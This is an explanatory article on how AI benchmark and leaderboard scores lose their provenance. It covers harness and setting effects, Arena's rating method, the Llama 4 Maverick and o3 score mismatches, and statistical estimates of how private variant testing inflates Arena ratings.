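# Provenance failures in public AI leaderboards and benchmark score reporting

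## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The tasks may be multiple-choice physics questions, bugs to fix in real software, or games whose rules the player has to work out. The score is often the share of tasks solved. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a standard definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, taken to represent some task or ability, that a research community has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods.

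A benchmark score measures the performance of a language model together with the set-up used to run it, even where a table lists only the model's name. The set-up includes software, settings, instructions and often a set of tools, all of which affect how well the model does. Readers can be badly misled when the listed name doesn't match what was tested. In 2025, for example, the leaderboard entry for Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick came from an experimental version that Meta had not released.

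### Who publishes scores

A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. One of the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its intended uses, often including test results. Developers also publish scores in their launch announcements.

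Benchmark owners also publish scores from running models on their own tasks. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on games that ARC Prize designed. Independent evaluators test other companies' models. One of them, Vals AI, says in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs every evaluation itself. The research group Epoch AI has a site that combines results from its own runs with figures collected from official leaderboards and other primary sources.

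Developers also collect scores from other sources. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared four launch tables from one week in September 2026 and found that Google had taken a score for Anthropic's Opus 5 from an Anthropic announcement. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second party's result to compare it with.

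### The parts of a tested system

The innermost part is the checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Training and later tuning produce many checkpoints, and several may have nearly the same name. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in voting data from 2025: a March preview rated 1098, a May preview rated 1075, and the final model, rated 1124.

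Serving software loads the checkpoint onto chips and passes along requests and answers. It can lower a score by cutting answers short or dropping a setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of several open models, whose weights anyone can download, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Every model's score varied with the company hosting it. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One never received the instruction about how hard OpenAI's gpt-oss should think, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do, so the scores vary more than in its regular results.

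A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It can affect a score by changing the length, style or format of the answers. System prompts vary even within one test library. An OpenAI library used a single sentence for some models, a lengthy prompt for Claude 3 Opus, and no system prompt for reasoning models.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Raising it can help a model solve more tasks, but it doesn't help every model. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested coding models on 20 feature requests for a web application, with three runs each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 35% at its default effort and 53% at maximum, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32% at both.

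Software generates an answer by sampling each next piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option, and therefore how much answers vary between runs. Common test libraries use different temperatures for the same benchmark, such as 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied both prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance could account for that spread.

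The harness is the software that controls a model's tools, memory, context and number of steps during a test. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many actions, because a model without a suitable tool or enough steps may fail at a task it could otherwise do. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

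Do such differences average out over a long enough test? Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined this with agent runs from 22 benchmarks. Their measure of reliability is a ratio:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Signal is the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Noise is any other variation that could reorder them. A reliability near 1 means that the ranking would probably stay the same under new conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-harness pairs. It fell to between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models, where the harness was treated as a condition that could have been different. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for models by at most about 0.1, because the small number of harnesses would still have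 limited it. An agent leaderboard can therefore be good evidence about model-harness pairs but, on some benchmarks, poor evidence about the models themselves.

### One attempt or several

A benchmark score needs notation to show how many attempts the system had at each task. A pass@1 score allows one attempt per task. A pass@k score is the share of tasks the system solves in at least one of k attempts. A cons@k (consensus) score uses the most common answer from k attempts as the system's submission.

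Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving every task, independently on each attempt. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model that scores 40% on one attempt scores 87% on four. But suppose another model always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is also 40%, and so is its pass@4. Nobody can convert one kind of score into the other without results for each task.

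The two multi-attempt scores also suit different uses. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is realistic for a program with a test suite but much less so for a question whose answer the user does not know. Submitting the consensus answer requires no such judge, only answers that software can match with one another. It helps when the right answer is the most common one and hurts when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. The software developer Simon Willison recently reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2% on a reverse-engineering test "within four attempts". Without that phrase, a reader would take the figure for a pass@1 score.

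A benchmark can run each task several times without giving the model extra chances to pass. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists three runs of each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and reports the result as pass@1. Averaging over the runs makes the estimate more stable without counting one success in three as a full pass.

### Test version, grader and date

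Benchmark owners revise their tests, and a new version may be much harder than the last. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) traces the two scores to versions 3.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, respectively. Evaluators may also run only part of a test. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues.

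The grader determines what counts as a success. It may be a pattern-matching script, a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person, and a faulty grader can mark right answers wrong. Kryukov and his co-authors regraded every run after discovering that their software had been restoring an application's old test files before grading. An agent that had finished a feature and properly updated the tests to match could therefore score zero.

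The date matters because the other parts can change while the name stays the same. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving newly released models than established ones, and that launch bugs tend to disappear later. A test in launch week may therefore measure a worse service than the one available a month later.

These effects grow with the amount of software between the model and the grader. On GPQA-Diamond, which is simple to run, Epoch AI found that developers' published scores matched independent runs.

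### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena has no answer key. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one reply before learning which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. The method for turning votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set it out as follows. Each AI model has an unknown strength. If model A has strength x and model B has strength y, then

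P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then stretch these numbers onto the scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With ratings a and b on that scale, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The final Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1124, led its May preview, at 1075, by 49 points. The power of ten is then 10^(−49/400), or about 0.75, so the probability that the final version wins a vote is 1/1.75, or 57%, even though a gap of this size can span several places in the ranking. Adding 200 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

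Published ratings come with confidence intervals, and the final Gemini model's interval ran from about 1118 to 1131. These intervals account for chance variation in the votes, but not for the possibility that the entry was a different version from the one the public can use, or had different instructions. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the developer may choose the system prompt for its entry.

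The method also assumes that each model stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that founded the leaderboard, warned that companies' hosted models may change without notice. LMSYS had itself been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, their ratings were 1201 and 1152. LMSYS said a change in Arena's users, rather than in the model, might explain some of the difference, but the pooled rating had still described neither version.

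### Provenance failure and two other faults

A score's provenance is the record of who ran the test, when they ran it, and which system, settings, software and test version they used. A provenance failure occurs when readers cannot tell what produced a score, or when the presentation misleads them about it. This can happen even if no one was dishonest and the score is not inflated.

Marie gives an example from the September 2026 launches. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model on the same named test. Marie suspects that the two runs differed in test revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, or in several of these, but a reader can't tell which from the two tables alone. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and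 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU because the evaluations used different harnesses.

Scores for the same model can differ without a provenance failure. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and labelled each figure with its harness. Matching scores don't prove much, since one company may have copied the other's table.

Provenance failure is easy to confuse with contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall answers that it could not have worked out, so its score will mislead even if the evaluator has recorded every setting. Another separate problem is using a test that measures the wrong thing. Arena votes, for instance, show which answers people prefer, so a reader who wants to know which answers are accurate needs a different test, however well the votes are documented. New questions would address contamination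 and a different test would address the mismatch, but neither would show which version of a model was tested. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise separates choosing objectives and benchmarks from running tests and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, January 2026).

### Three systems a reader may care about

Even a fully documented score can describe a different system from the one a reader has in mind. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or how far the technology has come, needs the best performance anyone can get from the model. Evaluators try to reach it through elicitation, which means raising the reasoning effort, tuning the harness and sometimes allowing many attempts. A high score obtained this way shows that the model has the ability, but a low score shows only that these methods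 didn't bring it out.

A score at the default settings is more useful to a company choosing a product, because the company will use those settings unless its staff change them. Scores can differ a lot between settings. In the web application tests, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna completed none of 60 runs at its default effort and 16 of 60 at maximum. The default result would lead a buyer to reject Luna for this work, even though at maximum effort it came within three runs of Fable 5.1 at about a fortieth of the cost.

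Most people also use the product differently from how a benchmark tests it. They write vague requests, stay on free plans, forget to attach the file, and accept wrong answers that a grader would have caught. A fixed set of carefully worded tasks doesn't measure any of this, so researchers have to observe people using the product. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST has begun to do so in a pilot programme called ARIA, which examines how systems behave when people use them in realistic settings.

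An evaluator may compare models on equal terms by running them all in one plain harness, without the features their makers normally supply. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 tasks in the official harness, and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings that it already uses in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. The lower score is useful for comparing rival models under the same conditions, but it is a poor guide to what a ChatGPT customer would get.

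## Have published scores come from models the public could not use?

Yes, and two of the best-known cases come from OpenAI and Meta. In December 2024 OpenAI announced scores for a version of its reasoning model o3 that differed from the one it later released. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena rating for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it did not offer for download. Both companies gave some sign that the tested model was special, but not enough for readers to tell how well the public version would perform.

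### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, and let anyone download their weights. In the launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credits Maverick with a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating, on the Elo scale used in chess, put Maverick second on LMArena (now Arena), slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement also invites readers to download Scout and Maverick that day.

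Users noticed a discrepancy within days. The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people found the model's behaviour on Arena drastically different from its behaviour on other services, even when they used the system prompt that Meta recommended. This made a different system prompt an unlikely explanation. The newsletter found in Meta's announcement that Arena's visitors had been voting on a different model.

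Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave another explanation for the mixed reports. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that the companies hosting them needed several days to get their set-ups right. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Hosts often serve new models badly at first, so his explanation was plausible, but it could not account for the Arena result because Meta had entered a different version there. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson who confirmed this, calling the entry "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

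Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the requests, replies and votes. It also promised to test the downloadable version and change its policies.

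The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 consistently wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. Arena's style control, a statistical adjustment, tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the ratings. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Style therefore explains some of its lead over rival models, but it still ranked high.

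The downloadable version entered the leaderboard about a week after the launch, in 32nd place. Tech Edition notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The thirty-place drop may exaggerate the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal ratings. Hosting problems soon after launch could also have hurt the model's results. Even so, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded a model that voters liked much less.

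In January 2026, the *Financial Times* published *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview with LeCun as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun told her that the "results were fudged a little bit". She adds in her own words that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

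LeCun was senior enough to know what happened, but a separate unit was responsible for Llama, and he was leaving Meta after disagreements about its direction. If Heikkilä's paraphrase is accurate, Meta may have switched versions on other benchmarks too, but the public evidence establishes a switch only on Arena.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 as a model it had not yet released. In April 2025 it released a model with the same name, and outside testers got much lower scores than those published in December on two benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private, developed by Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of puzzles that people find easy. The April figures come from *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) for FrontierMath and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize,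 2025) for ARC-AGI-1.

| Test | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | just over 25%, run by OpenAI | about 10%, run by Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 76% with low compute, 88% with high compute, tested by ARC Prize | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort, tested by ARC Prize |

The ARC-AGI-1 comparison is better controlled because ARC Prize tested both models on the same semi-private set of puzzles, so a different choice of problems cannot explain the drop. Missing answers cannot explain it either. At medium effort, the released o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well short of 76%.

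The released o3 has no usable score at high effort. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time, and those 37 were probably easier than the rest. ARC Prize found that early answers were more often correct, and that weaker settings also tended to fail on the puzzles left unanswered at high effort. ARC Prize kept these partial results off its leaderboard and asked people not to report them as scores.

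OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize lists several other changes:

- The released model could take images as input, while the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and use in products.
- The released model did not have access to as much computing power during a test.
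- OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

Computing power clearly mattered, since the preview gained 12 percentage points when ARC Prize lifted the computing limit. But all the changes were made at once, so the two scores aren't enough to work out how much each change contributed to the drop. Separating their effects would require running the released model with the preview's computing budget, or the preview with the released model's settings, and outsiders could do neither.

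The FrontierMath scores also came from different testers, as OpenAI ran its December test without Epoch AI. The notes on method in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* give three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, used more computing power on each problem, or run a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Differences between the preview and the released model may also explain the gap.

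The choice of problems can be checked with some arithmetic. A footnote in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the mix of difficulty in both versions of the benchmark. The earlier version had 25% of its problems in the easiest tier, 50% in the middle and 25% in the hardest. The later version had 20%, 40% and 40%. If a model solves shares p1, p2 and p3 of the problems in the three tiers, then

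earlier score = 0.25 p1 + 0.50 p2 + 0.25 p3

later score = 0.20 p1 + 0.40 p2 + 0.40 p3 = 0.8 × earlier score + 0.2 p3

A model that scored 25% on the earlier version would therefore score at least 20% on the later one, even if it solved none of the hardest problems. This assumes that problems within each tier were equally hard in both versions. Chance could move either score by a few points, but a fall to 10% probably has another cause.

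The harness and the computing budget may explain the gap. In its December chart, OpenAI showed two figures for o3, one below 10% and the other above 25%, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is close to what Epoch AI later measured. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch AI measuring 11%. OpenAI published its figure when it launched o3-mini, so a long delay between preview and release cannot explain that gap.

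Epoch AI's own limit on tokens (short pieces of text) may have contributed. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to one million per problem, because models were increasingly running out. The released o3 presumably had about 100,000 in April. If it needed more, it would have scored lower than it could have, but nobody can say by how much without running it again.

The choice of problems is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and the evidence points towards the set-up. It is not enough to separate the effect of a better harness from that of more computing power, or to rule out that the preview was better than the released model. Private problems make this harder. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people who cannot see the questions can hardly tell what a higher score means, since the model may only have solved problems that turned out to be easy.

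OpenAI's access to the benchmark raised a separate worry. The company had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see all the solutions except those to a planned holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about this arrangement. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on the material. The AI critic Gary Marcus told *Fortune* that OpenAI had designed the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was.

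Training on the solutions would be contamination, and no one can tell from the overall scores whether it happened. Comparing scores on the holdout problems with scores on the others could give better evidence, because a model trained on the solutions should do worse on the holdout problems, whose solutions its developer never had.

Today's FrontierMath scores can't settle the old dispute either. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors affected the test for both versions of o3, so they don't obviously explain the gap, but OpenAI's 25% isn't comparable with a score on the corrected test.

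### Reflection 70B and later cases

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for public download and called it the best open model in the world. Outsiders who tested the uploaded weights could not reproduce the advertised scores, and Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the original Llama on MMLU. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version did better, but testers could not inspect its weights, so its results could not confirm the scores claimed for the public one.

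All three cases are in the past, and none is evidence about the quality of these companies' current models. The problem has continued in other forms. In 2026, for example, a published score for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell, although customers could use the model itself.

Such cases seem to be exceptions, at least on tests that are simple to run, such as GPQA, where developers' own scores generally agree with Epoch AI's. Anyone with access to a model can rerun GPQA on it, but Arena ratings are harder to check because an outsider would need to collect thousands of votes.

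### Did the labels tell readers enough?

Companies can have good reasons to publish results for unreleased models, such as showing what the technology can do before it is cheap enough to sell. ARC Prize called o3-preview's 88% result a clear demonstration of what the model could do without limits on computing power. That result is still true even though the model released four months later was weaker, and it was useful to people tracking the progress of AI.

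Meta's announcement also included an unobjectionable preview of results for Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta said was still in training. Behemoth had its own name and no download link, so readers were unlikely to confuse its scores with those of a model they could get.

*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that Meta did not tell readers that the experimental Maverick's rating did not apply to the freely available model. The article also points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". This is a fair defence against the charge that Meta concealed the version entirely. But "experimental" usually suggests something early or unfinished, so a reader might expect the finished model to do at least as well. Readers needed to know that Meta had tuned this version for conversation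 and was releasing a different one.

Meta used the rating to support a claim about performance relative to cost, which made matters worse because buyers could get the released model's price but not the experimental model's performance. The experimental version also wrote longer replies, which normally cost more to generate, so its own ratio of performance to cost may have been less impressive even if each token cost the same.

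People also tend to drop the labels when they repeat a score. Even heise online, in an article about the mismatch, first gives 1417 as Llama 4 Maverick's score and only then explains that the tested version was different. OpenAI made the same mistake easy by calling both its models o3. Meyer accurately wrote in January 2025 that o3 had scored just over 25%, but anyone who read the article after April would naturally take this to mean the o3 in ChatGPT. ARC Prize's name "o3-preview" removes the ambiguity, but only for people who read its later reports.

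Some readers do distinguish between the versions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 rating as a marketing claim and warns against reading it alongside the results in Meta's model card. The survey appeared nine months after the launch, when most people choosing between Maverick and its rivals had long since decided.

Even a careful reader could not have corrected the score on launch day, because they could not tell from the phrase "experimental chat version" whether the released model would rank third or 32nd. Meta could have solved this by entering both versions and publishing both ratings, or by waiting until voters had tested the version it was about to release.

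### Arena's rule that the models must match

Arena now has a rule for this situation. Its leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, through downloadable weights, a developer interface (API) or a widely available service such as ChatGPT. Arena also accepts a model shortly before its release, provided that visitors can chat with it directly on Arena's site and the developer meets three conditions:

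- It publicly commits to making the model available within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

Arena marks the score as preliminary until the official release. It removes the model if the developer misses the two-week deadline, withdraws access early or releases something different. The model can return only after a new evaluation. Meta could not truthfully have given the written confirmation for its experimental Maverick.

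The deadlines are easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a model is available, but it is harder to check that the public model is identical to the one tested. The policy provides for removal if Arena determines that they differ, but does not specify a test. Arena's best evidence may be the votes. When a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena keeps its score preliminary until the public version has received enough new votes. A large difference between the old and new votes would suggest that the models may not be identical.

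Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a rating, and with that many votes for each of two models, it could not reliably detect a gap much smaller than 30 points between them. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of the win rate after 1,000 votes is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 points on Arena's rating scale. The difference between two such ratings has a standard error of about 16 points. More votes would make smaller gaps detectable. Arena would probably detect a gap as large as the 49 points between the May preview and the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a developer could make a modest change that the ratings would not clearly show. A change in Arena's visitors could also produce a gap between two identical models.

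Open weights make it much easier to check whether a score came from the released model. People caught the Maverick mismatch within days partly because they could run the released model and compare its replies with those on Arena. With a closed model, both Arena and the public send requests to the developer's servers and see only the replies. They can look for differences in style or ability, but they cannot inspect the weights, so they have to trust the developer that the same weights produced both sets of replies.

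The word "identical" also allows differences outside the weights. The policy does not require a developer to use the same system prompt on Arena as in its own app. A model could therefore satisfy the rule and still write in a different style for customers.

Under the rule, Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, as Meta did with 27 before the Llama 4 launch, and receive the results privately. A company can then release the variant that scored best and truthfully confirm that it is identical to the one on the leaderboard.

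## How much does testing many private versions raise a leaderboard score?

If a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model on Arena, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 13 points too high on average. The gain can be several times larger if some versions are better than others, but most of it is then a real advantage with Arena's voters that will remain after new votes. Both figures are calculated estimates, because Arena does not publish the ratings of private versions.

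Most of the public evidence about private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), an audit of Arena. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed six of the audit's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

### The audit and the 27 Meta variants

Several of the auditors, including the first author, work at Cohere, and others work at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere and the Allen Institute both have models on Arena. The auditors disclose Cohere's role and explain that it prompted the study. In 2024 they noticed that a Cohere model was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked Arena's organisers why, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private. Cohere has an obvious interest in showing that the leaderboard favours its rivals, but it also had records that most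 outsiders lack, such as the requests Arena sent to its servers.

The audit drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena removes private models from the data it releases, so the auditors looked for them on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, their software opened 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected the ratings. The auditors attributed 27 private models to Meta before Llama 4's release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard to Meta.

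Asking a model who made it gives imperfect evidence of its origin. Some of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT, and the auditors had only one reply from each of two of the 27 Meta variants. But about half of the 27 each gave more than 20 replies naming Meta or its Llama models, and LMArena did not dispute the number of variants when it responded to the audit.

LMArena disputed the charge that it had an "unstated policy" of letting favoured companies test many variants. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants. A small lab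 reading the 2024 policy could easily have missed that this was allowed, and the auditors found no academic lab doing it.

### The gain from luck alone

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error with standard deviation s. A single rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of N ratings is usually too high because the company has kept the variant with the most favorable error.

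The size of the effect follows from the normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one variant's error is below x standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N are below x is Φ(x)^N. The average of the largest error is then

expected excess = s × e(N), where e(N) = ∫ x d[Φ(x)^N]

The multiplier e(N) is 0 for one variant, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so nearly doubling the number of variants from 27 to 50 raises the excess by only an eighth.

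For evenly matched models, the error s is about 347/√votes rating points, which gives the following results.

| Votes on each variant | Error s | Expected excess, best of 27 | Expected excess, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |

A lead of 13 points corresponds to winning only 52% of votes, but where models are closely packed it can be worth several places.

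LMArena simulated identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This roughly agrees with the formula, which gives 14. Ties may explain the difference. A tie counts as half a win for each model, which makes the results less variable, and the formula would also give 11 if 40% of votes were ties. Singh and colleagues report a higher figure, 17.7, in their appendix because they approximated e(N) as √(2 ln N), which is too large for 50 variants.

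The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. On an ordinary benchmark they usually aren't, because all the variants answer the same questions and tend to be lucky or unlucky together. On Arena, each variant gets different requests and opponents. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) repeatedly resampled 135,632 public Arena battles and found almost no correlation between the ratings of two models from the same provider (−0.05 to −0.02 across five pairs). Picking the best of many variants on Arena therefore raises a company's score by nearly as much as the calculation predicts.

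Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves in March 2025, when they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped and that Singh and colleagues had left the intervals out. The current version of the paper includes them, at roughly 20 points either side of each score.

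LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise. If the intervals are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But this does not answer the auditors' objection, because a company that publishes only the better result exploits this noise. With two copies, it would gain about 6 points on average.

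### The gain from real differences

Companies have little reason to test identical copies. Near the end of development, they usually have several candidate models with different training data or settings, and some will appeal to voters more than others. The highest rating then reflects both luck and real differences between the models.

Suppose the variants' true ratings have standard deviation t and the errors still have standard deviation s. If both follow normal distributions, then

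expected gain over the average variant = e(N) × √(t² + s²)

real share of the gain = t² / (t² + s²)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes the same split for AI systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result.

If 27 variants receive 3,000 votes each and their true ratings have a spread of 20 points, the best measured rating will be about 42 points above the average variant's true rating. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. Luck adds less here than the 13 points it adds with identical copies, because the top variant now usually comes first by being better. New votes would remove the 4 points of luck and leave the other 38.

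The argument over the auditors' simulation was largely about the value of t. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the auditors had assumed. LMArena was responding to a claimed gain of 100 points or more. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, though one summary box still gives about 100 for ten. The criticism is fair, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points, and the auditors did not estimate that spread from real private variants.

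The paper's best evidence on how much variants differ is a second live test, of two different candidates for Aya Vision 32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did like one candidate more than the other. But two candidates from one company are far too few to show how much variants usually differ.

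LMArena also argued that real differences between variants are no problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The Decoder reports that LMArena sees it as positive if private testing helps companies tune their models to millions of people's preferences. This is a good argument when a company releases the variant it selected, because the variant's high rating is then mostly accurate, and people who use it for the kind of chat found on Arena will probably like it more. Singh and colleagues call the entire gain "selection bias" in their appendix, which is misleading because part of the gain reflects a real difference between the chosen model and the other variants.

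The rating can mislead readers who take it as evidence of more than voters' preferences. A company that selects among 27 candidates by Arena rating will get the one Arena's voters prefer, perhaps because of its tone or formatting, and that candidate may be no better than the others at writing software or checking a contract. In another of the auditors' simulations, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival entered only one. Readers could correctly infer that Arena's voters preferred the winner, but not that its maker had the better models overall. In the Llama 4 case, users did not get even the real part of the gain, because the version they could download was not the one Arena's voters had rated.

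### How large a lead has to be

Two 2026 studies examine how much confidence a published lead deserves. Neither could directly measure the effect of private testing on Arena because the private ratings remain unpublished.

Yang and Chen asked how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its model's lead stopped being statistically significant. They divided each lead by its standard error. In the usual test, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, this ratio must exceed about 1.64. If the company secretly picked the best of 27 variants with independent errors, the ratio must exceed about 2.7. For two models with 3,000 votes each, this raises the required lead from about 15 points to about 24.

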